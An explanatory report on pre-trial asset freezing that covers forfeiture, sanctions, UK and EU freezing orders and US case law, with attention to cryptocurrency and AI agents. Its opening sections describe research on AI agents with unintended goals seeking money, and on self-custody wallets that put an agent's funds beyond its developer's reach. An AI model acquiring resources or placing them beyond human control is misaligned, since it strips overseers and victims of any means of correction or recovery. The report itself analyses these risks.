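# Freezing assets before trial: forfeiture, sanctions, emergency powers, injunctions and AI systems with no legal identity

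## What it means to freeze assets before trial

Freezing an asset before trial means stopping its holder from moving it before a court has decided who is right. Governments do this to suspected terrorists and companies of hostile states, regulators do it to firms they think are cheating their customers, and private claimants ask judges to do it to people they say owe them money. In all these cases, money held at an institution is useful only while the institution honours it, so a hostile actor's wealth may depend on whether someone with legal authority can reach the institution before the money moves.

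The question now arises for AI systems too, because software agents have begun to hold and spend money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an AI system with goals its developers never intended may well seek money, since money makes nearly any goal easier to reach. They also argue that its victims may find nobody to prosecute and no funds to recover. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, observes that the people who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not anticipate software that carries out financial transactions with no human involved.

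### Freeze, seizure and forfeiture

A freeze stops an asset from being moved but does not change who owns it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions for the US Treasury, calls this "blocking". According to OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)*, the target of a block keeps title to the money but needs OFAC's permission to withdraw it, transfer it or use the other ordinary powers of an owner. Seizure goes further because officials take the asset into their own custody. Forfeiture, which many countries call confiscation, is permanent. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines it as a procedure that transfers ownership of an asset to the state. In civil forfeiture, the state can do this without first convicting anyone of a crime.

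Whether to freeze or seize an asset depends partly on what kind of asset it is. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) recommends freezing money in a bank account, but moving cryptocurrency into a government-controlled wallet. A bank will leave frozen money where it is, but anyone with a copy of a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key can empty the wallet, even if an official notice forbids it.

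A Guernsey case that FATF recounts shows how money can be frozen before anyone is convicted. In 2017 a private bank there discovered that the sole beneficiary of a trust whose money it held, apparently a plastic surgeon, was under indictment abroad for conspiring to pay and receive healthcare bribes. The bank reported this to Guernsey's financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. A Guernsey bank that fears it would commit a laundering offence by releasing money must ask the unit for consent, and the unit refused. That refusal worked as a freeze. The man pleaded guilty in 2018 and, as part of a plea bargain, gave up all $2.7 million to compensate victims.

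Outcomes this neat are uncommon. When FATF (2025) released the guidance, it rated more than 80% of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness in recovering criminal assets.

### Persons, things and custodians

A court can act against a person or against a thing. An order in personam commands a person, who must obey or face punishment, usually for contempt of court. In a proceeding in rem, the state or a claimant sues the asset itself, which becomes the named defendant. The owner may come forward to defend it, but the case can go ahead if no owner appears. This matters when nobody knows who controls a sum of money. An order in personam is of little use then, because no known person can receive it and fear the consequences of disobeying. The money can still be sued in rem if it is within the court's jurisdiction.

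Orders of both kinds often start ex parte, meaning that the judge or official has heard only the side that wants the order, because notice would give the target a chance to move the money. FATF tells countries to make such orders available and to provide notice afterwards and a real opportunity to contest them. For the most urgent cases, its 2023 standards also provide for a freeze without a court order, as long as a court can review it soon after. A country whose basic law requires a court order may use another mechanism that is reliably quick enough to stop the money from disappearing.

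A custodian, rather than the target, usually carries out a freeze. Custodians are banks, exchanges and other firms that hold assets for someone else and can refuse to move them. Marino and Juels point out that ordinary currency generally has to pass through such institutions, which gives governments a point where they can halt payments and freeze accounts.

Cryptocurrency can avoid the chokepoint because, in self-custody, the holder keeps the secret key and no firm stands between the holder and the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) bases its account of a financially independent AI system on self-custody. The agent controls its funds by holding the keys, without an account tied to a verified human identity, and pays for its own computing power and storage from its earnings. A developer who shares the wallet could still hinder the agent by withdrawing the funds, but would lose that ability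 by giving each copy of the agent its own wallet.

Money in a wallet may still be within reach, depending largely on which tokens the wallet holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, notes that new payment systems for AI agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. Circle and Tether, two of the largest token issuers, can disable their tokens in a given wallet and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Marino and Juels doubt that these controls suffice, because a user can choose exchanges and tokens with lax checks, or run the money through a mixer, a service that obscures where it came from. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that the plain wallet, which gives complete control to whoever has the key, suits autonomous agents badly, and proposes wallets with spending caps, human approval for large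 payments and emergency revocation. A court would then have someone it could order to act, but only if the person who set up the wallet had chosen to include these controls.

A legal person is a human being or organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, sue and be sued. A computer program is not a legal person. Under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports, an AI agent that moves money bears no legal responsibility when something goes wrong, and it is at best doubtful that it could own the money. An in personam order addressed to the agent would therefore bind nobody.

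### The ladder of evidence

Since a freeze comes before trial, whoever orders it has to act on less than full proof, and the standard varies from tool to tool. Reasonable suspicion, the lowest standard, requires some specific fact, more than a hunch, that points towards wrongdoing. Probable cause, the standard in the US Constitution for warrants, requires a fair probability that the facts are as the investigator believes, for example that an account contains the proceeds of a crime. In England, a private claimant who asks for a freezing injunction must show a good arguable case. The claim must be more than barely arguable, but the judge need not think it more likely than not to succeed. The balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence, is the ordinary standard for winning a civil case and requires that a claim be more probably true than false. Proof beyond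 reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, requires that the judge or jury be sure.

The standards of proof form only a rough ladder. Only the balance of probabilities corresponds to a number, anything over 50%. Probable cause concerns the facts, while a good arguable case concerns the strength of a lawsuit. The two also come from different legal traditions, so neither is obviously the higher standard.

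Freezes that require little proof are generally short. FATF asks only for reasonable grounds to suspect before an authority suspends a transaction, and it sees suspension as giving authorities time to seek a longer order, which needs stronger proof. Its general principle is that the more a measure intrudes on someone's rights, the more scrutiny it should get. Italy's financial intelligence unit can suspend a transaction for at most five business days. Latvia's can freeze assets for 40 days, and for 45 more if it identifies assets that are open to confiscation and passes the case to investigators. More than 100 countries already had some power of this kind when FATF made it a requirement in late 2023, but they use it on very different scales. The Italian unit suspended 25 transactions worth €8.7 million in 2023, while in the first ten months of 2024 the Chinese authorities suspended transfers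 of about $32.5 billion that fraudsters had taken from the public.

When the standard of proof is low, some of the people who lose access to their money will have done nothing wrong. Investigators and prosecutors went on to seize 98% of the more than €1.5 billion that the Latvian unit froze between 2018 and 2023. Seizure is also provisional, so while a second authority nearly always agreed with the unit, the figure doesn't measure how many of the owners a court would eventually have found to be in the right.

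### Speed, and the five delays behind it

A sanctions list, a court injunction and a bank's refusal to pay can be compared by how fast they work, what evidence they need, and whom or what they must name. Requiring stronger evidence slows a tool down, and so does having to name an owner who has hidden behind relatives and shell companies. An authority that suspends a transaction can often skip the search for an owner, because it needs to identify only the transaction and the firm handling it.

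The time it takes to freeze assets is the sum of five delays. The first is detection, the time before anyone with a reason to act notices that something is wrong. FATF describes a Singapore case from February 2024 in which a bank's fraud team spotted S$2.1 million in transactions from the account of an 82-year-old man. The authorities recovered S$1.3 million. The rest had gone overseas before anyone made a police report, so speeding up the later stages would not have kept it in Singapore.

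The next stage is gathering evidence, which means tracing the money and connecting it to an offence. Company registries are of limited help because they rarely show who really owns an asset. The decision to freeze comes next, and it is quickest where an intelligence unit can instruct a bank directly and slower where the unit must go through a ministry or a judge. Delivery is the time the order takes to reach the right custodian, who may be in another country and outside working hours. Compliance is the time the custodian then takes to act on the order. Cryptocurrency firms pose a particular difficulty at this stage because many settle transactions automatically, and FATF warns that a legal order may have no effect if it does not fit the technical system that has to carry it out.

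An invented example shows how the delays combine. Suppose that a fraudster has $10 million at an exchange and withdraws it at a constant rate over 48 hours. Detection takes ten hours from the first withdrawal, gathering evidence eight, the decision three, delivery two and compliance one. The total is 24 hours, by which time half the money has gone. In general, if the funds leave over M hours and the delays add up to D hours, the share caught is

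1 − D/M,

or zero when D exceeds M. The table gives the result for three total delays, with the 48-hour withdrawal beside a faster and a slower one.

| Total delay (D) | Money leaves over 2 hours | Money leaves over 48 hours | Money leaves over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0 | 50% | 96.7% |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 | 53.3% |

In the 48-hour case, every hour of delay costs about $208,000, whichever stage it occurs in. If the decision were instant, the share caught would rise from 50% to about 56%. Cutting detection from ten hours to five would instead raise it to about 60%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a tool shouldn't be judged only by how fast a judge or minister can sign an order.

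The model leaves out a lot. People who fear a freeze do not withdraw money at a constant rate, and if they send everything in one transfer, the freeze catches either all of it or none. The five delays also do not always begin with the first withdrawal. A government that prepares a freeze in secret can finish every stage before the target moves any money and so catch the whole sum, which is the main argument for acting without notice. The formula can understate what a freeze recovers, because money that has left one bank may still be within reach at the next. It can also overstate the amount, because a five-day suspension recovers nothing if it lapses before anyone obtains a longer order.

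A freeze fails most seriously when the holder immediately converts the funds into something nobody can freeze. The freeze must then come before the conversion, even if the money remains visible long afterwards. After the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance, for instance, the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) explains that these currencies have no issuer who could freeze them.

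## Proceeding against the thing: ship seizures, customs law and civil forfeiture

American law on seizing property before trial grew out of the difficulty of enforcing customs and piracy laws against ships. Once a ship that had violated those laws left for a foreign port, American courts often had no power over it, its crew or its owners. The solution was to hold the ship and sue it. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts this history in his concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Culley v. Marshall* (2024).

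Under the Collection Act of 1789, the first federal forfeiture law, a customs collector seized a ship or cargo on suspicion and then filed a forfeiture action in court. The collector could keep the property until trial unless the owner posted a bond to get it back. The action was in rem, meaning against the property itself, so the court needed jurisdiction over the ship or cargo but not over its owner.

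### The ship as offender

The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827). The Palmyra was an armed brig whose crew claimed it was a Spanish privateer, a private ship with a royal commission to attack enemy vessels. In August 1822 an American warship captured it on suspicion of piracy, after a short fight that killed one man and wounded six, and sent it to Charleston. The suspicion was well founded, because members of the crew had plundered two other vessels and the commission was for a 93-ton schooner under a different captain, while the Palmyra was a 160-ton brig.

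The owners argued that the government could not take the ship without first convicting someone of piracy. Justice Joseph Story rejected the argument, writing that in forfeitures of this kind "the offence is attached primarily to the thing", and that the case against the thing does not depend on any criminal case against a person. He also reasoned that Congress had provided no personal punishment for the acts in question, so the government could never have used the law if forfeiture had required a conviction.

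The owners nevertheless kept their ship. The justices disagreed about whether to condemn it, so a lower court's acquittal stood. But they unanimously cancelled the $10,288.58 in damages that the lower court had awarded, because the naval officer had probable cause to capture the ship. The owners therefore bore the cost of the seizure.

Lawyers often compare this doctrine with the deodand, an old English rule under which an object that caused a death, such as a cart or a horse, was forfeit to the Crown. English officials had to identify and value the object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015), and the Crown spent the proceeds on religious and charitable purposes in the dead person's name. The forfeiture of ships and smuggled goods took hold in American law, though the deodand never did. It was based more on the difficulty of catching the owners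 than on a belief that objects could be guilty.

### Seizing first and hearing the owner later

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court explained why forfeiture can be an exception in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). A company had leased a pleasure yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico, and the authorities there found marijuana on board. Police seized the yacht without warning anyone. They later notified the lessees but not the company, which learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. Everyone agreed that the company had not known about the drugs.

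The Court upheld both the seizure and the forfeiture. Seizing the yacht gave the local courts jurisdiction over it and stopped its illegal use, and an owner warned in advance could have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it. The Court also thought it important that public officials had decided to seize the yacht, since it had recently struck down laws that let private creditors have goods seized on little more than their own word. The urgency argument fits the facts rather poorly, because the police found the marijuana in early May 1972 and did not take the yacht until 11 July. The Court considered whether this kind of property could disappear and did not require proof that this yacht was about to.

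Nearly twenty years later, in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to land. Federal prosecutors had sued a house in Hawaii more than four years after police found about 89 pounds of marijuana there. A magistrate approved the seizure after hearing only the government's side, and the government began collecting the owner's rent of $900 a month. The Court held that the owner should have had notice and a hearing first, unless there was an emergency. A house cannot be moved out of reach, and the government could prevent its sale by filing a public notice of the lawsuit and could ask for a restraining order if it feared damage. The justices also warned that a hearing with only the government present gives an innocent owner little protection against mistakes.

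Neither decision concerned money in an account, but the Court's reasoning about the yacht also applies to money, which is easier to move than any ship. Cryptocurrency is even easier to move than a bank deposit.

### The link to an offence

Civil forfeiture requires a connection between the asset and an offence that Congress has listed. A suspected criminal's ownership is not enough. Section 981 (U.S. Code, *Title 18, Chapter 46*) covers property involved in money laundering and the proceeds of many other crimes, including bank fraud and computer hacking. If the government argues that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must prove a substantial connection between the two. This requirement also applies to cryptocurrency, including in the November 2026 forfeiture action over Binance funds. The government need not convict the offender, but it must prove that an offence occurred. This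 may be harder if only an AI system acted.

Terrorism is the major exception. The government can forfeit all the assets, foreign or domestic, of anyone who plans or carries out a federal crime of terrorism, even assets that had no connection to the crime.

Money is hard to link to a crime because one dollar is like another. The IRS's *Civil Seizure and Forfeiture* (2026), a manual for the US tax agency's criminal investigators, gives an example. Someone deposits $10,000 of laundered money in a bank account on Monday. By Wednesday the balance has fallen to zero, and the same person then deposits $10,000 of clean money. On Friday the government seizes the account. Under the ordinary rules of tracing, the government would lose because the laundered dollars are gone and the account holds only clean ones.

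Congress has therefore relaxed the rule for cash, bearer instruments, precious metals and funds in accounts at financial institutions. For up to a year after the offence, the government can bring a case against identical property found in the same account without showing that it is the original property. The relaxed rule does not mention cryptocurrency, so for tokens in a self-custody wallet the government would ordinarily have to trace the actual proceeds.

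Another provision lets prosecutors reach money deposited abroad. Many foreign banks keep accounts at American banks to handle dollar payments. If a customer deposits forfeitable money at such a foreign bank, US law treats the deposit as if it were in the bank's American account, and prosecutors can seize an equal sum there without tracing the money to that account. The customer's balance abroad may be untouched, at least at first, but the foreign bank has lost the same amount and has a strong reason to recover it from the customer.

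The government's title to forfeitable property dates from the offence, so a criminal cannot defeat that title by giving the property to a relative. But a buyer who paid a fair price and had no reason to suspect anything can keep the property.

### From affidavit to trial

A federal seizure normally begins with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an investigator sets out the facts linking the asset to the offence. A prosecutor takes it to a judge, who issues a seizure warrant if the facts amount to probable cause. The procedure is the same as for a search warrant, and the judge does not hear from the owner. Agents can seize property without a warrant in some circumstances, for example if they have probable cause and find it during a lawful arrest or search. A warrant is valid anywhere in the United States, and the government can send it to a foreign country that has agreed by treaty to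 carry out such requests.

A prosecutor can instead ask for a restraining order, which leaves the asset where it is but bars anyone from moving it. Section 983 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets out the main rules, and section 981 adds an order for cases where someone has been arrested or charged abroad. The table shows the government's options before it files a forfeiture case.

| Measure | What the government must show | Owner heard first? | Initial time limit |
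|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure warrant | Probable cause that the asset is forfeitable | No | None in the warrant itself |
| Restraining order without notice | Probable cause, and that notice would put the asset at risk | No | 14 days |
| Restraining order with notice | A substantial probability of winning, a risk of losing the asset, and a need that outweighs the hardship | Yes | 90 days |
| Restraining order after a foreign arrest or charge | The foreign charges, and grounds to believe that the person has forfeitable property in the United States | No | 30 days |

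The foreign-arrest order is the easiest to get, because it is meant to hold the property while evidence of probable cause arrives from abroad. But it requires that someone has been arrested or charged, so it doesn't help when nobody knows who controls the money. Congress lengthened the limit on orders without notice from ten days to 14 in 2009, but the IRS manual, reissued in November 2026, still lists the limit as ten days.

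As the table shows, a seizure warrant needs no more evidence than a 14-day restraining order and does not expire in the same way, even though a warrant takes the asset from its owner and a restraining order only stops the owner from moving or disposing of it. A government that expects a long investigation therefore has little reason to choose the milder restraining order.

An agency can forfeit cash of any value, and most other personal property worth up to $500,000, without going to court if nobody files a claim. It must send a notice letter to everyone with a known interest within 60 days of the seizure, and it publishes the seizure on a government website for 30 days. The letter must give the owner at least 35 days to file a claim under oath. If no claim arrives, whether because the owner is absent, unknown or too frightened to come forward, an official signs a declaration and the property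 belongs to the United States.

A claim moves the dispute to court. The government then has 90 days to file a complaint against the property or return it, unless it obtains a criminal indictment that covers the property or a court grants more time. The owner has 30 days after receiving the complaint to file a claim in court, and another 20 to answer the complaint. If both sides use all their time and the letter sets the shortest permitted deadline, the owner's first claim arrives on day 95, the government sues on day 185 and the owner's answer is due on day 235, nearly eight months in and still before trial. The court must suspend the case if it finds that exchanging evidence would harm a related criminal investigation.

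The government faces looser deadlines when it seizes a large bank account. A bank account does not count as cash for this purpose, so the government must go to court to forfeit one worth more than $500,000, even if nobody claims it. According to the IRS manual, the statutes set no deadline for filing the complaint in a case that starts in court, and the 60-day notice rule does not apply. The manual suggests that 90 days from the seizure would be reasonable.

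At trial the government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the property is forfeitable. It can use evidence gathered after it filed the complaint, and a judge cannot dismiss the case on the ground that the government had too little evidence when it filed. The investigation may therefore continue for months while the owner is without the property.

### What the 2000 reform changed

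Many of these protections date from the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. Before then, the government only had to show probable cause, and the owner then had to prove that the property was not forfeitable. The Act put the burden of proof on the government and raised the standard to a preponderance of the evidence. It also let owners file a claim without posting a bond and gave innocent owners a uniform defence. To use it, an owner must prove, by the same standard, either that they did not know about the crime or that they did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out.

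Although the government now has to prove more in each case, the same Act lets it seek forfeiture over far more kinds of crime. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Civil forfeiture* section show that Congress replaced a clause about mail and wire fraud against financial institutions with one covering every crime that can give rise to a money laundering charge.

Some of the safeguards do little for someone whose money has been seized. An owner can ask for property back before trial if going without it would cause substantial hardship, such as having to close a business. But the rule excludes cash and electronic funds unless they are the assets of a legitimate business. None of the Act's general rules apply to forfeitures under the customs laws, the tax code or the main sanctions statutes.

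### Wrongful seizure and the cost of contesting it

In *Culley v. Marshall* the Supreme Court considered how long a state can make an innocent owner wait for a hearing. Halima Culley had bought a car for her son to use at university in Alabama. In February 2019 police stopped him, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and took the car. Police also took Lena Sutton's car after they found methamphetamine while a friend was driving it. Alabama filed forfeiture cases within two weeks of each seizure, but Culley didn't get her car back for 20 months and Sutton for 15. Both argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early hearing on whether the state could keep the cars while the cases went on.

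The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate, earlier one. Judges decide whether a hearing is timely by considering the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing and whether the delay did any harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on two customs cases from the 1980s and on the fact that forfeiture laws did not provide for early hearings until the late twentieth century. States may still provide early hearings, and several do, including Alabama, which changed its law while the case was under way.

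The two women's cases are weaker evidence of slow courts than the figures alone suggest. Culley took six months to answer the complaint and more than another year to ask for a ruling that she was an innocent owner. Sutton did not respond at first. Once each woman asked for that ruling, the state court granted it within seven weeks. But a person with a good lawyer would have asked at once, and many owners have no lawyer. Federal law provides a free lawyer in forfeiture cases only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the property is the owner's home or a court has already appointed a lawyer for a related criminal case. An owner who wins can generally recover legal fees from the government, but has to pay them first.

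Critics mainly object that the police often profit from forfeiture. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that in 32 states and the federal system, the proceeds go to law enforcement budgets. In one survey she cited, more than 60% of police agencies said they depended on forfeiture. Wayne County, Michigan, allegedly charged owners $900 to get back a seized car the first time, $1,800 the second and $2,700 the third. Owners who refused allegedly had to attend four or more meetings with prosecutors before the case could reach a judge. In one Massachusetts county, journalists found more than 500 instances in which the authorities had held property for at least ten years before starting a forfeiture case.

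Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared much of this concern. He noted that federal forfeitures brought in $2.5 billion in 2018, and that some agencies reportedly concentrate on small sums because owners would spend more fighting for the money than it is worth. He also questioned whether a practice that made sense for ships bound for foreign ports is justified against people the government could take to court.

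Both justices cited an estimate, from a Buckeye Institute brief supporting the car owners, that as many as 80% of civil forfeitures come without a criminal conviction. This does not show that 80% of owners were innocent. Some will have been smugglers who abandoned their cash or suspects who fled, and civil forfeiture exists to reach such people. A low rate of contested cases does not show that the owners were guilty either, since it can make sense to give up $1,000 rather than pay a lawyer to recover it. Neither figure shows how often the government takes property from the wrong person.

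Governments reply that notice would let the property vanish. That is a strong argument for seizing money before telling its owner, and the critics in *Culley* did not dispute it, but it is a weak argument against an early hearing once the government has the money. Against early hearings, Alabama and the federal government argued that officials need time to find everyone with a claim to the property and to coordinate with criminal investigations, and that an early hearing would amount to holding the trial twice. These concerns about workload and secrecy may justify a delay of weeks, but it is difficult to see how they could justify a delay of years.

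Culley and Sutton also pointed to the law of arrest. Police who arrest someone without a warrant must normally bring that person before a magistrate within 48 hours. Kavanaugh answered that the magistrate only checks briefly for probable cause, whereas Culley and Sutton wanted a full contested hearing with witnesses and defences, which would give a car more protection than an arrested person. His reasoning would still allow a judge to check quickly whether there was probable cause to take the property, but the Court did not adopt that compromise.

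### Account freezing orders in Britain

Since 2018, police and other investigators in Britain have been able to ask a magistrates' court for an account freezing order under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. The court must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or that someone intends to use it for such conduct. Investigators can apply without notice if a warning would endanger the case. The order forbids anyone who operates the bank account from withdrawing money, but the court can make exceptions for living costs and legal fees. It can last up to two years.

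The British freeze is an exception to the usual pattern, in which freezes on weak evidence are short. It requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause an American prosecutor needs for a 14-day order, yet it can last about fifty times as long. It is milder in other respects, since the money stays in the bank and the owner can ask the court at any time to change or end the order. To take the money permanently, the authorities must either give notice and receive no objection, or persuade a court on the balance of probabilities. They do not need a conviction.

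In April 2024 Britain introduced a matching order for cryptocurrency, the crypto wallet freezing order. The test is the same, and the order can also normally last up to two years. It applies only to wallets that a crypto firm with a connection to the United Kingdom administers for a customer. For self-custody wallets, the 2024 rules instead let officers seize devices and written keys that give access to the funds, and move the cryptocurrency into official custody, but only if they find such a device or key.

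Both orders attach to an account or wallet, so investigators can act before they know who really owns the money. The orders resemble the old proceedings against ships in this respect, although they work by restricting what people may do.

### The European Union's new minimum rules

EU countries have mostly tied confiscation more closely to criminal cases against people. *Directive (EU) 2024/1260 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. States must be able to freeze property quickly when a court may later confiscate it. They must also empower their asset recovery offices, the national bodies that trace criminal property, to immediately freeze property they have found if it is in imminent danger of disappearing. This emergency freeze lasts only about a week, which gives the authorities time to get an ordinary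 freezing order.

Speed also depends on tracing assets, and the directive may matter more for its tracing rules than for its emergency power. eucrim's *New Directive on Asset Recovery and Confiscation* explains that asset recovery offices must have access to registers of property, vehicles, companies and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company). An office that can search these registers directly need not spend days asking other agencies for the information.

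The directive does not go as far as American law in allowing confiscation without a conviction. It requires states to allow confiscation where there was a suspect to prosecute but the prosecution failed because the suspect died, fell ill or fled, or because too much time had passed. It also provides for confiscating unexplained wealth connected with organised crime, if a court is satisfied that the property came from criminal conduct. It does not require states to adopt the general American rule that the government can sue any listed kind of property without prosecuting anyone.

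The directive took effect in May 2024, and member states had until 23 November 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. A state that adopts them on time may still lack the staff or database connections to freeze assets within hours. The European Commission has until November 2028 to report on how states have carried out the directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1260*.

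## Sanctions that take effect at once: from wartime blocking to designation of individuals

Civil forfeiture depends on a link between an asset and a crime, and a judge usually approves the seizure, but US sanctions require neither. Once the Treasury puts someone on its sanctions list, American banks must freeze that person's money, including money earned lawfully, although no judge has seen the evidence. This power comes from a wartime law that Congress later adapted for peacetime emergencies.

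### From enemy property to peacetime emergencies

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed the President to block enemy property and control financial dealings with enemy countries during a declared war. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 13438*, a report on sanctions over Iraq, describes how presidents came to use the Act for other purposes. In 1933, in peacetime, President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close American banks while gold was flowing out of the country. Congress immediately ratified his decision and extended the Act to any national emergency a president declared.

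Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940, and Roosevelt froze both countries' American assets the next day. Neither country was an enemy of the United States. The freeze was meant to keep the money from the occupiers, who could have forced Danish and Norwegian owners to hand it over. Congress amended the Act that year to cover financial transactions in which any foreign state or national had an interest. In 1941 it also let the government take title to foreign property, so that an enemy could not hide assets in an apparently innocent company. From then on, a freeze did not imply that the owner had done anything wrong.

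Presidents kept using the Act for matters that had little to do with war. Kurlander notes in *No Reason for Disturbance* that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since 1933. Congress responded in 1977 with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which confined the old Act to wartime and created a separate power for peacetime. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then block property, prohibit transactions and issue licences for exceptions.

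In October 2001 Congress also let the President take title to some foreign property when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take the Iraqi government's frozen funds, which he set aside for rebuilding Iraq.

### The Iran freeze of November 1979, hour by hour

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. According to a Justice Department history of the crisis, government lawyers advised three days later that President Jimmy Carter could use IEEPA, which no president had yet invoked, to block Iranian assets. On 11 November they set out the steps he would have to take to issue an order immediately. Treasury officials led the drafting and began several days before Carter needed the order.

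At 4:45 a.m. in Washington on 14 November, a Treasury watch officer read a French news agency's report that Iran was about to withdraw its money from American banks. Officials checked and found that no withdrawals had begun. At 5:45 Treasury Secretary William Miller woke Carter and recommended that he sign the order. Carter signed it at 8:00.

Carter recalled in his memoirs, which Kurlander quotes, that he hesitated only because a freeze might frighten other foreign depositors into moving their money out of the United States. His press secretary therefore stressed that the order covered the Iranian government, its central bank and the bodies they controlled. Private Iranians could still use their accounts.

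The freeze caught nearly $6 billion. It came so quickly only because the lawyers had started work before that day. The target was also unusually easy to deal with because the central bank held its deposits openly, so nobody had to trace them through shell companies or prove a connection to a crime.

Time zones made the freeze more urgent. At 4:45 a.m. in Washington it was already 9:45 in London, where American banks had branches. Carter's order covered Iranian dollars in those overseas branches too. This part was the most open to legal challenge, and litigation followed in English, French and German courts. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, a record of a White House meeting in early 1980, reports that the freeze was holding but that a French court would probably rule against it. The crisis ended before the courts settled the matter.

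Some banks that had lent money to Iran used its deposits to repay themselves, known as a set-off. In January 1981 Iran agreed to free the remaining 52 hostages in exchange for the release of the frozen assets and a tribunal to hear claims, so the United States needed that money back. An order published by OFAC required the banks to cancel every set-off they had made since 8:10 a.m. on 14 November 1979, ten minutes after Carter signed the freeze.

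### The need for a foreign interest

IEEPA lets the President block only "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and only if the property or the person dealing with it is subject to US jurisdiction. The statute gives no explicit authority over purely domestic transactions.

Courts have read "any interest" broadly. The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that the Treasury listed in December 2001 for supporting Hamas, argued that Hamas had no legally enforceable claim to its money. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in 2003 that the interest need not be enforceable. An American organisation's money in an American bank can therefore fall within the power if the organisation holds it for the benefit of foreigners. The Congressional Research Service mentions a suggestion that even a large deal between Americans might qualify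 if it affected a foreign economy. That reading would nearly eliminate the requirement of a foreign interest, and the courts did not need it to decide the charity cases.

The requirement could matter more when nobody knows who controls a cryptocurrency wallet. The unidentified holder might be an American, or a program that an American started, and officials would still need some basis for saying a foreign person had an interest in the funds.

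President Donald Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Act never mentions taxes or duties, and that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it.

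The ruling left the blocking power intact. Roberts described the nine verbs in the relevant clause as separate ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans who deal with them, such as blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. He cited earlier presidents' sanctions orders as evidence of what the Act allows. Presidents have used the Act to freeze assets since 1979, though none before Trump had used it for tariffs.

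The ruling could still help opponents of an unusually broad block. Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim an extraordinary power, and they refused to make an exception for emergency laws. They noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the one over Iran. The other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary. The Supreme Court expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. Somin (2026), in *The President Doesn’t Have Unlimited Power to Impose Import Bans*, argues that most of the legal restrictions on tariffs also apply to import bans. Even if that is right, freezing a listed person's bank account is much closer to IEEPA's wording and to past practice.

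In June 2026, in *Cali v. Trump*, the D.C. Circuit allowed sanctions against a United Nations official to take effect, according to the ACLJ's *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect*. The ACLJ, a legal advocacy group, had filed a brief in the case and welcomed the result.

### From hostile states to listed people

The Iran order named a government, but in 1995 President Bill Clinton used IEEPA against Colombian drug traffickers, naming several in his order and letting the Treasury add others who helped them. Congress thought this successful enough to copy in a separate statute, the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act of 1999.

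The United States greatly expanded the practice after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 23 September President Bush signed Executive Order 13224, which declared an emergency over terrorism and allowed the Treasury to designate people and organisations as "specially designated global terrorists". The order covers people who commit terrorist acts and anyone who acts for them, is controlled by them, or gives them money, goods or services. It also covered anyone "otherwise associated" with them until a California court found that phrase unconstitutional in 2006 and the Treasury adopted a narrower definition.

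Bush's order also states that the government need not warn targets in the United States, because they could transfer their money instantly. In *Lopez Bello v. Gacki*, Judge Henderson (2024) relied on *Calero-Toledo*, the yacht case, to explain why the Treasury could freeze a businessman's assets before hearing from him.

In October 2001 Congress added the power to block property "during the pendency of an investigation". The Treasury can now freeze everything an organisation owns while still deciding whether to list the organisation. As with a full designation, nobody may deal with the organisation without a licence, and anyone who does risks prosecution. The statute sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

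By 2018, officials were adding nearly 1,500 people and entities to the list in a single year, according to Gordon (2025), in *US Treasury Department Blacklisting and the Barriers to Delisting*.

### From the evidence file to the bank

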